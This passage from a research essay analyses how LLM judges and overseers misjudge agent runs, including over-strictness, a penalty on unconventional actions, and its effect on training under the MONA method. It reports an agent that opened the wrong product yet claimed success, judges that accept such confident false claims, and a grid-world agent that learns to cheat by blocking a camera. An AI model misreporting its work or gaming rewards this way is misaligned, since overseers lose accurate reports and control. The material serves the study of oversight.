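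None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each judge accepted had failed. The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, also rejected 17% of the successful runs. The automatic rules supplied with the tasks accepted fewer failures but rejected 44% of the successes. One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and failed an agent that gave the same name in a full sentence. A test of novelty bias that used these rules as its answer key would have the problem described earlier, where the key rejects correct work.

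Lù and colleagues found that the judge often believed the agent's own account. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened a product in the first row and wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge agreed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measured this weakness by asking judges to distinguish real successes from failures that agents had reported as successes. The score was the probability that a judge would rate a random failure as more likely to have failed than a random success, so guessing would give 0.5. On one of its two benchmarks, no judge scored above 0.65 under any prompt, even with a full specification of the task. Among failed runs, the judges rated those where the agent admitted failure as more likely to have failed than those where it claimed success.

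An agent's confident account of a strange plan could hide the judge's penalty for strangeness. A study of unusual trajectories should remove the agent's commentary or rewrite it in the same style for every run, as with comments in code.

Other judges are too strict. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) tested a judge based on OpenAI's o4-mini on the same collection of trajectories. On the harder office tasks, 90% of the runs the judge accepted were real successes, but it accepted only 17.3% of the successful runs. Figures from Lù and colleagues imply that this group had 52 successful runs, so the judge accepted nine and rejected 43. *AgentHorizon* (2026), which covers longer computer tasks, warns that two judges with similar overall scores can make opposite kinds of error. It also notes that rejecting successful runs removes useful examples from training data.

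The closest evidence on unusual routes comes from *trajectory-judge* (2026), though the result concerns a fixed rule, not a language model. The rule required an agent's steps to follow a set sequence. It caught all 50 cases where researchers had planted a wrong tool and raised no false alarms on clean runs. But when agents did the tasks themselves, it flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the study's main checker had passed. A language-model judge that treated the expected sequence as the only correct one could make the same mistake.

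These errors can affect what agents learn. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that agents performed better when their training rewards came from judges that scored higher on its benchmark.

None of these studies compares common and rare routes to the same result. The collection from Lù and colleagues includes at most four agents per task, which gives too few runs to show which routes are rare. An experimenter could run agents on each task a hundred times, group the successful runs by route, and compare how often a judge rejects runs in each group. This experiment would still cover only tasks that end soon enough for someone to check the outcome.

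### Random errors and a constant penalty in training

On a year-long task, a developer may have to reward an agent's steps long before the outcome is known. The MONA method bases each reward on an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent would learn the best possible policy if the forecasts matched each action's value assuming perfect play afterward. They also tested what happens when the forecasts contain errors.

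The test used a simulated four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent is meant to push one box into the hole, where a camera detects it and ends the task. Each box earns a reward of 1, so the agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. For the overseer's forecasts, the researchers calculated how much reward an honest policy could still earn from each position, then added random errors with mean zero and standard deviation $\varepsilon$.

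An agent that optimised only one step at a time learned to push in a single box when forecasts were accurate, but did so less reliably as the errors grew. Letting the agent optimise its actual rewards over several steps could make up for this, though too many steps brought the cheating back. Even with large errors, some intermediate number of steps gave good performance without cheating. In a further comparison with $\varepsilon = 0.9$, almost as large as the reward for a box, agents given forecasts cheated more than agents given none. The paper gives no threshold at which errors become harmful, and a threshold for this grid would probably not apply elsewhere.

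A novelty penalty is a different kind of error because it always lowers the scores of the same actions. In the first section's example, a conventional action is worth 0.60 and an unconventional one is worth 0.70. Suppose each score the judge gives has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The agent tries each action $n$ times and learns the one with the higher average score. The difference between the averages has a standard deviation of $0.3\sqrt{2/n}$, which shrinks as $n$ grows. The table shows how often the agent learns the worse action.

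| Scores per action | Random errors only | Random errors and a penalty of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 55% |
| 100 | 1% | 88% |
| 1,000 | Almost never | Over 99.9% |

More training corrects the random errors, but when there is a penalty, it makes the agent more likely to learn the wrong action. Random errors may do more harm in real training than they do here, because an agent that gets a few low scores for an action may stop trying it.

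The errors in the grid experiment seem to fall between these two cases. Farquhar and colleagues apparently added them once and then reused the same forecasts, so the overseer would have made the same mistake about a position every time. Fixed errors like these would leave the agent with the worse action in 41% of pairs like the two-action example, however long it trained. But they would favour unconventional actions as often as conventional ones, so the experiment can't show how well MONA would cope with a penalty that always falls on the unconventional action.

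A small penalty on unusual steps can also compound over a long task. Suppose a good plan needs ten unusual steps, and an overseer who scores each step separately approves each one with probability 0.9. If the verdicts are independent, the overseer approves all ten only about 35% of the time. A judge that scored only the finished result might not detect the unusual steps.

### Predicting the penalty in a held-out domain

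Researchers can't measure how much a judge undervalues unconventional year-long plans without knowing what those plans are worth. But they can test whether a judge's penalty for unconventional actions carries over from one checkable domain to another. They would measure this penalty for many judges in chess, logic puzzles and code, then use the results from two domains to predict those in the third, holding out each domain in turn.

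The penalties first need a common scale, for example by dividing each one by the difference between the judge's scores for good and bad conventional actions. In the hypothetical chess example, the judge marked the unconventional move down by 8 points and scored the good conventional move 15 points above the bad one, which gives $8/15 = 0.53$. In the code example, the penalty was 12 points and the difference was 73, which gives 0.16. For options that were about equally rare, the judge's penalty was therefore about three times as large in chess, relative to how far apart it scored good and bad conventional actions.

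Judges with large penalties in two domains may also have large ones in the third, even if the sizes differ. That would be enough to help a developer choose the least biased judge, but correcting a judge's scores would also require predicting the size of the penalty.

Imprecise measurements could hide a real correlation between judges' penalties in two domains. With 155 matched pairs, as in the earlier example, the standard error of a penalty is about 3.5 percentage points. If the true penalties have a standard deviation of 5 points across judges, about a third of the variance in the measured penalties would be noise. The measured correlation would then be about 0.67 even if the penalty carried over perfectly. With 600 pairs per domain, it would be about 0.89. The study would also need about 20 judges to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.6, and more if many of them came from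 the same model family.

Web tasks would be the most useful held-out domain, because their steps resemble those of longer-running agents but their outcomes can still be checked. Researchers could also make checking harder within one domain, for example by showing the judge only the first half of a derivation and asking how likely it is to lead to a valid proof. If the penalty for unconventional steps grew as the judge saw less, results from fully visible solutions would probably understate the penalty on long plans.

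A successful prediction would be only partial evidence, because every domain in the test has an answer key and judges may behave differently where none exists. But if penalties in chess and logic puzzles did not predict the penalty in code, there would be little reason to expect them to predict how a judge treats a company's purchasing plan.
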